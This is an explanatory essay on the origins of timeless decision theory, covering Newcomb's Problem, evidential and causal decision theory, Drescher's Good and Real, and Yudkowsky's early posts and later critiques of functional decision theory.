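# The origins of timeless decision theory: Drescher's Good and Real and the early LessWrong debate on Newcomb's Problem

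## Newcomb's Problem and the decision theories in dispute before 2006

Timeless decision theory is an account of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, set out in a 2010 paper. Under it, an agent should choose as though it controls the output of the computation it runs, wherever that computation runs. Gary Drescher had already argued in his 2006 book *Good and Real* that a person can have reason to act for the sake of something the act does not cause. From January 2008, Yudkowsky and others debated the same question online, often on the forum LessWrong. Most of this writing is about Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle that philosophers had by then disputed for almost forty years.

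### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The Predictor, a being with an excellent record of forecasting people's choices, sets two boxes before you. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The Predictor has already made its forecast, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it foresaw one-boxing. You know all this. Nozick added that if the Predictor foresees that you will let a random event decide, it leaves the opaque box empty. He repeated this condition in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 *Scientific American* column consisting largely of his comments.

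| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the predictor has done, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, so decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing. Yet nearly everyone who one-boxes gets a million dollars, while nearly everyone who two-boxes gets a thousand. Nozick wrote that almost everybody finds the right answer obvious, but that people split about evenly on what it is. Of the first 148 letters from the magazine's readers, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured both, and most of the others said that the situation could not arise.

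Two decision theories stand behind the two answers. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by how good the world probably is, given that one does the act. Let *p* be the chance that the Predictor forecasts correctly, whichever way you choose. Then EDT values the options as follows:

- One-boxing: 1,000,000 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 1,000,000*p*
- Two-boxing: 1,000 × *p* + 1,001,000 × (1 − *p*) = 1,000,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000

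One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005, so the Predictor need only be slightly more accurate than a coin flip. At 90 per cent accuracy, the expected payoffs are $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it would cause. Your choice comes after the Predictor has filled the box, or not, and has no effect on the contents. A causal theorist therefore assigns some probability *q* to the box being full and uses the same *q* for both acts:

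- One-boxing: 1,000,000*q*
- Two-boxing: 1,000,000*q* + 1,000

Two-boxing wins by $1,000 for every value of *q*.

Both theories multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results, but they disagree about which probability to use. EDT uses a conditional probability, the chance of the million given that I take one box. In a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested using the probability of a counterfactual, a statement about what would be true if something, perhaps contrary to fact, were so. Here the counterfactual is "if I were to take one box, the million would be there". Since taking one box does not cause the forecast, this is exactly as probable as the million being there already. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the suggestion and published it in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision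 Theory*. Lewis sided with the two-boxers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, a paper named after the one-boxers' taunt. He argued that, whether or not the million is there, nobody at that point has a choice between taking it and leaving it.

### The smoking lesion

A one-boxer might try to restrict the dominance argument to cases where the act is no evidence about the state of the world. The argument would then not apply to Newcomb's Problem, where the act is very good evidence. Nozick considered this restriction in 1969 but rejected it because of cases like this one. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for that disease also gives its carriers scholarly leanings. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player. His choice of career cannot change who his father was, but choosing baseball would be good evidence that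 he lacks the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason.

The best-known case of this kind concerns smoking. *Against Newcomb* (Coelho 2025) quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed's version, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. Suppose that smoking does not cause lung disease, but that an inborn condition, in many retellings a lesion, causes the disease and separately disposes people to smoke. You would enjoy smoking but care far more about your health, and you do not know whether you have the lesion.

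Suppose that 80 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of non-smokers have the lesion, that everyone who has it falls ill, and that the illness counts as a loss of 1,000,000 and the pleasure of smoking as a gain of 1,000. Under EDT, smoking has an expected value of 1,000 − 800,000 = −799,000 and abstaining has one of −200,000, so you should abstain. But abstaining is only evidence that your lungs are healthy and does nothing to protect them. Under CDT, the chance of the lesion is the same whether or not you smoke, so smoking is better by 1,000. CDT looks right here, and the case became the standard objection to EDT.

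Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", which Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. Someone who feels that desire (the "tickle") already has the evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds nothing to it, so EDT permits smoking. Lewis doubted that people know their own motives so well. The defence also undermines EDT's case for one-boxing. If the Predictor worked from beliefs and desires that you can inspect for yourself, then once you have inspected them your choice is no further evidence about the box, and EDT recommends two-boxing. Eells accepted that result. Anyone who wants to take one box and also to smoke therefore needs a principled difference between a prediction and a lesion, and neither EDT nor CDT supplies one.

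### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The same conflict arises without a Predictor. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two isolated players each choose between cooperating and defecting. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If defecting earns a player $1,000 and a player receives $1,000,000 when the other cooperates, the payoffs are the four numbers in the table above, with the other player's choice in place of the box.

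Lewis argued in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem. In his view, a forecast can come from any process that resembles your own decision closely enough, and another person in your predicament is a rough replica of you. If the two players think alike, each one's choice is evidence about the other's. Lewis would still defect, "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", a conclusion that John Leslie found deplorable in his 1991 paper *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*. José Luis Bermúdez, whose objection Coelho reports, denies that the two problems are the same. He argues that a game in the proper sense needs players who choose independently. If I treat your move as tied to mine, I am choosing against a background, as I would with the weather, rather than playing against you. This is a fair point about what the word "game" means, but it leaves open what two players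 who know they are alike should do.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in his 1983 *Scientific American* column that rational players in a Prisoner's Dilemma should cooperate. If the problem has one rational answer, he reasoned, all fully rational players will find it, and if they know this about each other, they know they will choose alike. They will then either both cooperate or both defect, and both do better by cooperating. Hofstadter called this superrationality. A causal theorist can accept that rational players choose alike and conclude that they will all defect, so the argument also needs the premise that a player may deliberate as if their own choice settled everyone's. Hofstadter's players must also know that the others are superrational, since a cooperator who meets a defector gets nothing.

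### Causal graphs and interventions

Causal graphs make CDT's position precise. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. *Probabilistic Causal Models* uses an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which the season affects both whether a sprinkler is on and whether it rains. Suppose that half of all days fall in the dry season, that the sprinkler runs on 80 per cent of dry-season days and 20 per cent of wet-season days, and that rain falls on 10 per cent of dry-season days and 50 per cent of wet-season days. The overall chance of rain is 30 per cent. If you see the sprinkler running, the dry season becomes more likely and the chance of rain drops to 18 per cent. If you turn the sprinkler on yourself, you learn nothing about the season, and the chance of rain stays at 30 per cent.

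Turning the sprinkler on is an intervention, which sets one variable by hand and leaves every other mechanism alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this as "breaking the arrows" that lead into the variable in the graph. The new value still affects variables downstream but not those upstream.

Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, draws the corresponding graph for Newcomb's Problem. The agent's disposition affects both the choice and the forecast, which together determine the payoff. Seeing someone one-box is evidence about their disposition, and therefore about the forecast. Intervening to set the choice removes the arrow from disposition to choice. The forecast then keeps its prior probability, the *q* of the causal calculation, and two-boxing is better by $1,000. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour used such graphs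 in 1994 to argue that CDT is the theory on which an agent treats its own act as an intervention. Hitchcock (2016), in *Conditioning, intervening*, extended their proposal to choices that involve crystal balls and time travellers.

Schwarz objects that such an intervention may not exist. If the disposition fully determines the choice, nothing can set the choice independently, yet a robot whose program determines its every move still has decisions to make. He does not conclude that one should one-box. A causal theorist can treat "the box is full" and "the box is empty" as separate hypotheses and find two-boxing better under each, without cutting an arrow in the causal graph. Both methods recommend two-boxing because they hold the forecast fixed while varying the physical act.

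### Dependence without causation

A few writers before Drescher denied that this was the right thing to hold constant. In *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, Terence Horgan (1981) granted that the contents of the box do not depend causally on the choice, but argued that they depend on it in another way. He held that this other dependence matters at least as much, and takes precedence when the agent is certain that the forecast is correct. Given that certainty, "I take one box" logically implies that the box contains the million. This rules out two of the four cells in the table, leaving the agent to choose between a million and a thousand.

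Horgan supported this with Lewis's own account of counterfactuals, which held that they are vague. We usually hold the past fixed and ask what would have followed, but some contexts call for a "backtracking" reading, on which we reason from the supposed event back to its history, as in "if the match had not lit, nobody would have struck it." Horgan thought Newcomb's Problem was such a context. If I were to take both boxes, the Predictor would have foreseen it, and the opaque box would be empty.

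Causal theorists such as Howard Sobel were not persuaded. Sobel held that the case for taking both boxes is the same even if the Predictor is certain to be right, because a one-boxer who gets the million would still have had $1,000 more by taking both. He was using the ordinary reading of that counterfactual and Horgan the backtracking one, and neither reading refutes the other. Horgan ended up close to this view. In the essays on the problem collected in *Essays on Paradoxes*, he traces the puzzle to a conflict between standards that are all part of the ordinary concept of practical rationality.

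Coelho raises a different objection. To know before choosing that my choice will match the forecast, I would have to know of some mechanism that ties the two together. If the mechanism bypasses my deliberation, I have no decision to make, and if my deliberation is effective, I can no longer be sure of the match. But a mechanism could predict my choice by going through the same deliberation, and Leslie had described one in his 1991 paper.

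Leslie begins with a perfectly symmetric, deterministic universe in which your double stands across the plane of symmetry and does whatever you do. When you throw a stone at a bird, you don't cause your double's throw, but you ensure it, in the sense that if you were to throw, your double would too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as causing for getting a second bird killed. Your double also quasi-causes your throw, and quasi-causing can run backwards in time. Suppose the Predictor has a computer model of you and your surroundings that runs faster than you do. If you take the $1,000, you quasi-cause the model to have taken a model $1,000 earlier. The Predictor, having watched the model, then leaves the opaque box empty, which is ordinary causation.

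Leslie did not think the replica had to be perfect. Nozick had presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the Predictor were right only 60 per cent of the time, and Leslie answered that he would not. At that accuracy, the expected payoffs under EDT are $600,000 for taking one box and $401,000 for taking both. Leslie also applied the idea to elections, arguing that a voter's decision to turn out quasi-causes some like-minded people to do the same, including, he admitted, some who vote for the other party.

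Leslie also drew the distinction needed to justify both one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Two agents with similar natures quasi-cause each other's behaviour, he wrote, but neither quasi-causes the shared factors that make them similar. Lighting a cigarette may therefore quasi-cause your identical twin to light one, but it does not quasi-cause anyone's genes or the disease that comes from them. This separates the two problems, provided the Predictor's forecast comes from something that decides as you do. By the same rule, a Predictor who only tested for a gene that goes with one-boxing would give you no reason to one-box. Leslie thought that vivid stories would do more than new terminology to correct people's intuitions, and his paper gives no general procedure for working out what an agent quasi-causes and how strongly.

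The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a different argument for one-boxing, which needs only ordinary causation, in his November 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He pointed out that you could base your choice on anything in your head, such as whether the names in some childhood memory contain an odd number of letters. A Predictor who is reliably right about the boxes must therefore be able to predict everything else about you, and Aaronson counted a simulation that good as another instance of you. On this view, you cannot tell whether you are the person in the room or the simulation, and if you are the simulation, your choice causes the box to be full or empty.

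Aaronson added in the comments that the aim in either case is to enrich the real you. On that assumption, CDT can recommend one-boxing. If *s* is the chance that you are the simulation, one-boxing gains $1,000,000 with probability *s* and loses $1,000 with probability 1 − *s*, so it is the better choice when *s* is above about one in a thousand. The argument depends on the claim that good prediction requires a full copy of you. One commenter replied that if the argument became famous, the Predictor would only have to check whether you had read it and agreed.

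## 2006: Drescher's Good and Real and acting for what one cannot cause

Drescher, a computer scientist who had earlier written on artificial intelligence, came to Newcomb's Problem through determinism. In *Good and Real*, he defends the view that the universe is a machine and that people are machines within it. Tom Clark, in his July 2006 review, also titled *Good and Real*, describes this universe as a four-dimensional space-time in which past, present and future events are all equally real. In the last third of the book, Drescher addresses why anyone should bother to choose anything if the future already exists.

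Drescher presented his answer again in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of artificial intelligence. A transcript of the talk, "Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation", appeared on LessWrong. He warned his audience that he had no formal theory, only test cases and the answers a successful theory would plausibly give.

### Choice in a fixed world

Imagine a computer program that simulates a world with agents in it. The program's starting conditions and rules determine everything that happens in that world. One agent stands between a piece of fruit and a cliff. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left. It prefers the fruit, so it moves right.

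Drescher calls this computation a choice. In a passage of the book that Clark quotes, choice is "a process of examining assertions about what would be the case" if one did this or that, and then selecting an action by preference. An agent that goes through this process really chooses, even if the outcome is predetermined, just as a motor really exerts force even if its motion is predetermined. A fatalist who sees no point in deliberating will reach fewer of its goals than an agent that deliberates. An engineer who wanted successful agents would therefore build ones that choose, and natural selection would favour them too.

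The agent never moves left, but it has to reason about what would happen if it did, and that reasoning keeps it off the cliff. Choice therefore depends on a counterfactual relation between acts and outcomes, which Drescher called "would be-if" in the talk.

A commenter on the transcript accused Drescher of a logical slip. Determinism rules out the agent acting differently with the same laws and the same earlier state of the universe. It does not follow that acting differently is impossible in itself, so the commenter denied that the act is "inalterable". The commenter thought the main argument survives, and it does, because Drescher needs only the claim that an outcome can be settled in advance and still depend on the agent's choice.

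### Means that are not causes

You have a reason to do something when a state of affairs you want would hold if you did it. Usually the act would cause that state, but Drescher argues that it need not. An act has a subjunctive means-end relation to any state that would hold if you did the act, whether or not the act causes it.

In the talk, Drescher describes causation as running from earlier to later, with causal relations specifying how the universe computes each state from previous ones. A subjunctive relation can run the other way, but it is more than a correlation. A falling barometer is correlated with an approaching storm, but pushing the needle down would not bring one, so someone who wants rain has no reason to push it.

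According to Clark, the book introduces the idea with an example about crossing a street safely. The talk used a stranger example, in which the total state of the universe at some moment has property P if the laws of physics lead from it to Drescher's right hand being up a billion years later. If the universe is deterministic and Drescher wants, on a whim, the state of a billion years ago to have had P, he need only raise his hand, because that state had P if he raises it and lacked P if he doesn't.

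Raising his hand neither changes nor causes the past. Yet he claims exactly as much choice about whether the ancient state had P as about whether he raises his hand, since in a deterministic universe both were settled from the start. If he kept his hand down because nobody can change the past, he would needlessly give up something he wanted, as a fatalist does.

The wish is artificial, because "the ancient state had P" means nearly the same as "my hand goes up now". But whether Drescher has a reason to raise his hand still depends on how we read the counterfactual. If raising the hand is an intervention in a causal graph, it changes nothing upstream, so the ancient state has or lacks P whatever the hand does. Drescher then has no reason to raise it. In the talk, he said that Lewis's and Pearl's accounts of counterfactuals are not necessarily the right ones for making choices, but he did not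 propose another.

### Newcomb's Problem with opaque and transparent boxes

In Drescher's version of Newcomb's Problem, the Predictor runs a fast simulation of you, as in Leslie's, starting from a detailed snapshot of you and your surroundings taken a few minutes before you choose. Drescher conceded that this is physically implausible but thought it logically possible as long as the simulation does not have to simulate itself. The box therefore has to be opaque. If you could see its contents, you would know the simulation's result before choosing, so the simulation would have to predict its own result to predict you.

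The argument about the raised hand then carries over:

1. You take one box if and only if the state in the snapshot was one that leads, by the laws of physics, to your taking one box.
2. If and only if the state was like that, the Predictor foresaw one-boxing and put the million in the box.
3. So if you were to take one box, the million would be there, and if you were to take both, it would not.

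Horgan had reached the same conclusion using a backtracking counterfactual, which he defended as one legitimate reading among others. Drescher makes the stronger claim that this is the relation to use when choosing, and that the agent in front of the fruit already relies on it.

Two-boxers often say that the problem is rigged against rational people, as if an examiner gave marks only for wrong answers. Drescher replied that the student in such an exam does not know about the rigging, whereas you do and can take it into account. This will not persuade a causal theorist, who thinks the Predictor has already made its prediction by the time you can take anything into account. The talk also leaves out the smoking lesion. Drescher described the theory in his book as "modified evidentialist", and since unmodified EDT gives the wrong answer about smoking, his theory depends heavily on the modification.

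In the transparent-boxes problem, you can see into both boxes before choosing. The Predictor simulates what you would do if you saw a million dollars in the larger box. If the simulated you takes only that box, the Predictor puts the million in the real one; otherwise it leaves the box empty. What you would do on seeing an empty box makes no difference. The Predictor also doesn't have to predict its own simulation, because it presumes that you see the money.

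If you look and see the million, CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes. EDT does so because you already know what is in the larger box, so your choice can give you no further evidence about it. Drescher would still take only the million and leave the $1,000. Nothing can change the fact that the box is full, but he argued that if you were to take both, the state in the snapshot would have been one that leads to your taking both on seeing the million, and the Predictor would have left the box empty. According to Clark, the book also argues that acting for the sake of something can be rational even when you know you already have it. Clark was sympathetic but admitted that the argument had not become intuitive to him on a first reading.

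Drescher said this advice was too "shockingly counter-intuitive" to defend in a short talk, but he pointed out that people who accept it do better, since the Predictor never shows the million to anyone else. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 critique of a later theory that also recommends one-boxing, argues instead that taking both boxes is rational because doing so guarantees you $1,000 more, even though most people who take both leave with only $1,000.

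Some figures, which are not Drescher's, illustrate the disagreement. Suppose the simulation is right 99 per cent of the time, and everyone takes both boxes on finding the larger one empty. People who would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million then average 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. People who would take both boxes average 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000. But among those who do see the million, the ones who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more. Drescher's remark about who does better is true of kinds of people, but he also needs the subjunctive relation to turn it into advice for someone already looking at the money.

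### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Golden Rule

Drescher regarded the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma as closer to real life, since it needs neither determinism nor a Predictor. His payoffs to you are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $99 | $0 |
| You defect | $100 | $1 |

Each player cares only about their own winnings. Both can find the correct answer, and each knows the other can. Defecting always gains a dollar, so two players who reason causally end up with $1 each.

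Drescher reasons that if he, as a correct solver of the problem, were to cooperate, then cooperating would be what correct solvers do, so his opponent, who is also a correct solver, would cooperate too. He compares this to predicting someone's answer to a sum by doing the sum yourself. Hofstadter's argument for cooperation needed the premise that a player may deliberate as if their own choice settled everyone's, and the subjunctive relation is meant to supply that premise. The other player would cooperate if you did, so you can cooperate for the sake of their cooperation without influencing it.

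Drescher put no number on how alike the players must be, but his payoffs allow an illustration. Let *p* be the probability that the other player matches your choice, whichever you make. Then the options are worth:

- Cooperating: 99 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 99*p*
- Defecting: 1 × *p* + 100 × (1 − *p*) = 100 − 99*p*

Cooperation is better when *p* is above 100/198, or about 0.505. At *p* = 0.9, its expected value is $89.10, compared with $10.90 for defecting. The threshold is low because defecting against a cooperator gains only a dollar. If the payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, *p* would have to exceed 5/7, or about 0.71. A causal theorist would reject the calculation at any value of *p*, as in Newcomb's Problem.

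Drescher moved from this game to ethics. The person you help is often not the person who can help you, but your decision whether to help one person may be symmetric to a third person's decision whether to help you. If so, you have a reason to help, even if your possible benefactors never learn of it. You have this reason even if you know they have already helped you, as in the transparent-boxes problem. Drescher noted that the result resembles the Golden Rule and Kant's categorical imperative. An act can cause net harm to your interests and still serve your goals, because of what others in your position would do if you did it.

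*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a 2010 LessWrong post, quotes a passage of the book that offers a conjecture about why people feel drawn to one-boxing and altruism. Many people feel the pull of one-boxing even if they take both boxes, and many feel altruistic inclinations that they do not act on. Drescher suspected that both feelings come from mental machinery that recognises means-end relations even when they are not causal, and that natural selection favoured this machinery because it is correct. In his view, people who do not see their moral intuitions this way experience them as a sense that others simply deserve good treatment. One commenter on the post preferred the more ordinary explanation that natural selection made people care about their children and dislike breaking promises. Standard decision theory can treat these as ordinary preferences, in which case moral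 behaviour is no evidence for acausal reasoning.

As Drescher said in the talk, the argument for cooperation assumes that everyone involved is perfectly rational and knows that the others are. He hoped that enough of the relation would hold, perhaps in a weaker form, between people of limited rationality, but he knew of no satisfactory treatment and called the question open. Since nobody is perfectly rational, the step from the Prisoner's Dilemma to everyday ethics is a conjecture until someone answers that question.

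### Objections to the relation and to the ethics

In a review also titled *Good and Real* (28 April 2009), the investor and blogger Peter McCluskey agreed with Drescher about Newcomb's Problem, superrationality and morality but found the reasoning unconvincing. Drescher places the subjunctive relation between causation and correlation. McCluskey could not see why it should count as more than a correlation unless it was equivalent to causation. He preferred to say that choosing one box causes the money to be there. He thought the paradox comes from confusing the time when a person makes a choice with the time when they notice it is irrevocable.

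McCluskey's proposal keeps causes before their effects if the real choice happens before the Predictor fills the box. But then the person standing in front of the boxes, whom Drescher wanted to advise, has already chosen, and advice about what to do comes too late.

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offered an alternative to both halves of McCluskey's dilemma. Two calculators working on the same sum must show the same answer if neither makes an error, though neither affects the other. If both happen to be pink, that is only a correlation, because the second would still be pink if the buyer of the first had chosen green. Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the answers "subjunctive dependence" and treat causal dependence as a special case of it. An accurate prediction is linked to your choice in the same way. But this approach requires the agent to consider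 what would follow if a computation gave a result that it logically cannot give. The same difficulty already arises in Drescher's Prisoner's Dilemma. If cooperating is the correct answer, then "a correct solver defects" is a contradiction, and it is unclear what would follow if it were true.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote regularly on LessWrong, criticized the book in the comments on *Recommended reading for new rationalists*, a post of 9 July 2009. He quoted McCluskey and said that he too had trouble understanding the subjunctive relation. He also thought that the book's chapter on ethics overlooked a difference he had described in an earlier post between Newcomb's Problem and the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and he called the oversight "a fatal flaw".

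Newcomb's Problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma give you different incentives. In Newcomb's Problem, you gain nothing by looking for a clever reason to take both boxes, because a good enough Predictor foresees the search and its result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other prisoner is only someone reasoning as you do. If you alone find a reason to break the symmetry, you collect $100 instead of $99, so each player has a motive to look for one. Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, had treated everything that separates the two puzzles as "inessential trappings", but he favored defecting in one and taking both boxes in the other, so he had no argument for cooperation to defend.

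Yudkowsky evidently wrote the reply to Dai, since Dai's answer treats "Staring into the Singularity", an early Yudkowsky essay, as the replier's own work. Judging by a comment on *Don't Revere The Bearer Of Good Info*, Yudkowsky had finished his own posts on free will before reading Drescher. In the reply, he agreed that the incentives differ and that this may complicate the logic of the problem. He suggested that deciding to spend effort on finding a way to defect could itself count as defecting, at least with some probability. This works for two players who are exact copies, because each starts searching if the other does. But if the players differ in ability, both may search and only one succeed, which is the case of imperfect rationality that Drescher had left open.

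*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether the two problems are equivalent for every agent. The chance of a match may depend on your choice. Suppose the other player cooperates in 30 per cent of the cases where you cooperate and defects in 80 per cent of the cases where you defect. With Drescher's payoffs, the calculation used above gives $29.70 for cooperating and $20.80 for defecting. Cooperation still has the higher expected payoff, although most cooperators here get nothing. Few people would find the case for cooperating as compelling in this example as when the two players are near copies.

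Yudkowsky largely agreed with the critics about the would-be-if relation. He saw Drescher as making "partial progress toward a solution" and doubted that Drescher would disagree. Drescher had said in the talk that a fully convincing case would require a theory of this relation, and that he had not presented one. Yudkowsky also thought, after speaking with him at length, that Drescher was trying to derive too much of morality from decision theory.

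Another comment in the same thread, apparently by Dai, reports that Drescher had come to consider both the approach in *Good and Real* and a newer "meta-circular" one inadequate, and was starting over. The comment must date from after July 2009, because it mentions updateless decision theory, Dai's proposal. Under that theory, an agent chooses the best rule for mapping inputs to outputs without first updating on what it has observed. Drescher reportedly found the theory more promising but was not sure it was right either.

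## 2008: Yudkowsky's argument that rational agents should win

On 31 January 2008, Yudkowsky published *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. When he started LessWrong in February 2009, he used his Overcoming Bias posts as initial content, according to *Timeline of decision theory*.

Drescher had tried to describe a relation between act and outcome that would justify one-boxing. Yudkowsky wrote that he already had a decision theory that one-boxes. He did not present it, but he explained why he had looked for one. He thought most decision theorists judged their theories by the wrong standard. "Rational agents should WIN," he wrote, and by winning he meant getting whatever you care about, including other people's happiness.

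In Yudkowsky's version of the problem, a predictor called Omega has been right on all 100 occasions so far. He proposed to start from the agents who leave with the most money, work out what sort of agents they are, and let that determine what counts as reasonable. A causal theorist will object that taking one box makes sense only if you believe your choice affects its contents, a belief the theorist considers absurd. Yudkowsky replied that you can just take the box without believing this.

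Yudkowsky also described a version with higher stakes, in which your daughter has a disease that kills 90 per cent of patients. The transparent box holds a serum with a 20 per cent chance of curing her, and the opaque box may hold one with a 95 per cent chance. He expected a parent to wish that one-boxing were the reasonable choice, and thought that anyone with this wish should revise their idea of what is reasonable. But the dominance argument still applies, and the higher stakes give a parent who accepts it more reason to take both boxes. If the serums work independently, taking both raises the chance of a cure from 95 to 96 per cent when the opaque box is full, and from zero to 20 per cent when it is empty.

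### The reward goes to the choice

Yudkowsky answered the complaint that Newcomb's Problem is rigged against rational people by comparing the Predictor with beings that really would be unfair. One might reward people born with a particular gene, whatever they chose. Another might reward only those who list their options in English and pick the last in alphabetical order, and pay nothing to someone who picked the same option for another reason. The Predictor pays anyone it expects to take one box, whatever reasoning they use, so Yudkowsky saw no ground for complaint.

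In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky turned this into a class of "decision-determined" problems, in which the payoff depends on what the agent decides, not on how it reaches the decision. He needed a limit like this because no theory does best in every situation. Wolfgang Schwarz pointed out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that someone might offer causal theorists excellent options and their rivals only bad ones. A commenter who defended the rival theory agreed and replied that no decision theory can protect its followers from such a person.

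A causal theorist can deny that Newcomb's Problem is fair, because the Predictor pays according to its forecast rather than the choice itself. Yudkowsky and Soares later defined a fair problem as one in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz argued that if "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often beat their theory. Causal theorists will say that the payoff in Newcomb's Problem also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent does not control. Calling the problem fair therefore assumes that the contents depend non-causally on the choice. Drescher tried to describe this dependence with his subjunctive relation.

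The smoking lesion shows why Yudkowsky needed such a relation. Abstainers are better off on average, but someone who copied them would give up smoking and gain nothing. Yudkowsky's remark about genes points to the right answer, since the harm comes from an inborn condition and not from a choice. But telling the two apart requires a theory of what depends on a choice, which comparing winnings does not provide. By 2010 he claimed that his theory recommended one-boxing in Newcomb's Problem and also gave the causal answer in "Solomon's Problem", a puzzle of the same kind as the smoking lesion.

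### Rachel and Irene

The post quotes James Joyce's answer to "why ain'cha rich?", the best-known one from a causal theorist, which appears in his 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. In Joyce's version, a psychologist has put $1,000,000 in the bank account of anyone she expected to refuse an offer of $1,000. Irene is rich after refusing the offer, while Rachel accepted it and is not.

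Rachel explains that she knew she was the type who takes the money, and that the psychologist knew it too, so she could reasonably conclude that her account was empty and that $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type who refuses it. Rachel admits that she does, but Joyce denies that this concedes anything, because Rachel is wishing for "Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Rachel could get $1,000 or nothing, while Irene could get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000. With Irene's options, Rachel would have taken the $1,001,000.

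Yudkowsky answered that you should never end up envying someone else's mere choices, a principle he treated as part of the definition of rationality. You may envy their genes or their cheerful temperament. But he thought Irene had nothing Rachel lacked except a disposition to choose differently, and Rachel was free to choose differently. "Just do the act you envy," he wrote. He suspected causal theorists of redefining winning as something other than having more money. He compared this to people who jump off cliffs complaining that people who stay put had started with an unfair advantage.

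The cliff comparison is weak, because staying put causes you to survive, while refusing $1,000 does not cause anyone's account to be full. The principle about envy is harder to dismiss. Rachel envies Irene for having been someone who was going to refuse when the psychologist made the forecast. She does not envy the refusal itself, which would have left her with nothing because her account was empty. Yudkowsky regarded that earlier fact about Irene as nothing more than her choice. Joyce treats the disposition and the choice as separate, and by the time Rachel gets the offer, only the choice is up to her. A reader who agrees with Joyce can accept the principle and still take the money. Yudkowsky wrote that he had not given a "knockdown criticism" of CDT, which would take a book or a thesis.

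### An AI that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky worked on self-modifying AI, which gave him an argument that did not depend on feelings about regret. Causal theorists agree that if you can commit to one-boxing before the Predictor examines you, you should, because the commitment then causes the box to be full. An AI with access to its own source code can easily commit by editing it. If you build an AI that takes both boxes, and it foresees that it might meet the Predictor, it will turn itself into one that takes one box. If it expects problems of this general kind without knowing the details, it will have to become an agent that does well on them in general. Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could formally specify such an agent, and said that he had.

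On this view, a theory is flawed if its followers have to protect themselves from its later advice. In the blog post *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts that you should commit if you can, but he describes this as turning your future self into an automaton that carries out your plan and no longer makes a decision. CDT can then consistently recommend setting up the automaton beforehand, and taking both boxes if you failed to set one up, because these are different acts with different effects.

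Schwarz also noticed that few of the one-boxers in a class he taught followed EDT. Many were thinking of the benefits of commitment, and after some discussion they agreed that the same reasoning implies taking one box even when both boxes are transparent. This is Drescher's answer, which EDT rejects.

The argument also proves less than it seems to. A causal agent will edit its code to one-box only where the edit can affect the prediction. Suppose the Predictor scans an AI on Monday, and the AI first hears of such games on Tuesday. Nothing it does on Tuesday can change Monday's scan, so it will rewrite itself to one-box against predictors who examine it from then on, but to keep two-boxing against any who examined it earlier, which is not the agent Yudkowsky wanted. In the usual version of the puzzle, the player learns of the game only after the boxes are in place. That player has no causal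 reason to leave the $1,000, although the self-modification argument does give an engineer a strong reason not to build a CDT agent.

### Whether the richer agent chose better

In 2018, Schwarz criticized functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT that Yudkowsky developed with Soares. An agent following FDT considers what would happen if FDT itself recommended one act or another. Schwarz doubted that FDT agents do better than CDT agents, and that it would matter much if they did.

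Schwarz's main example is blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you will never be in this position again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend not to target people who refuse. "How is that even relevant?" he asks, given that the demand has already arrived.

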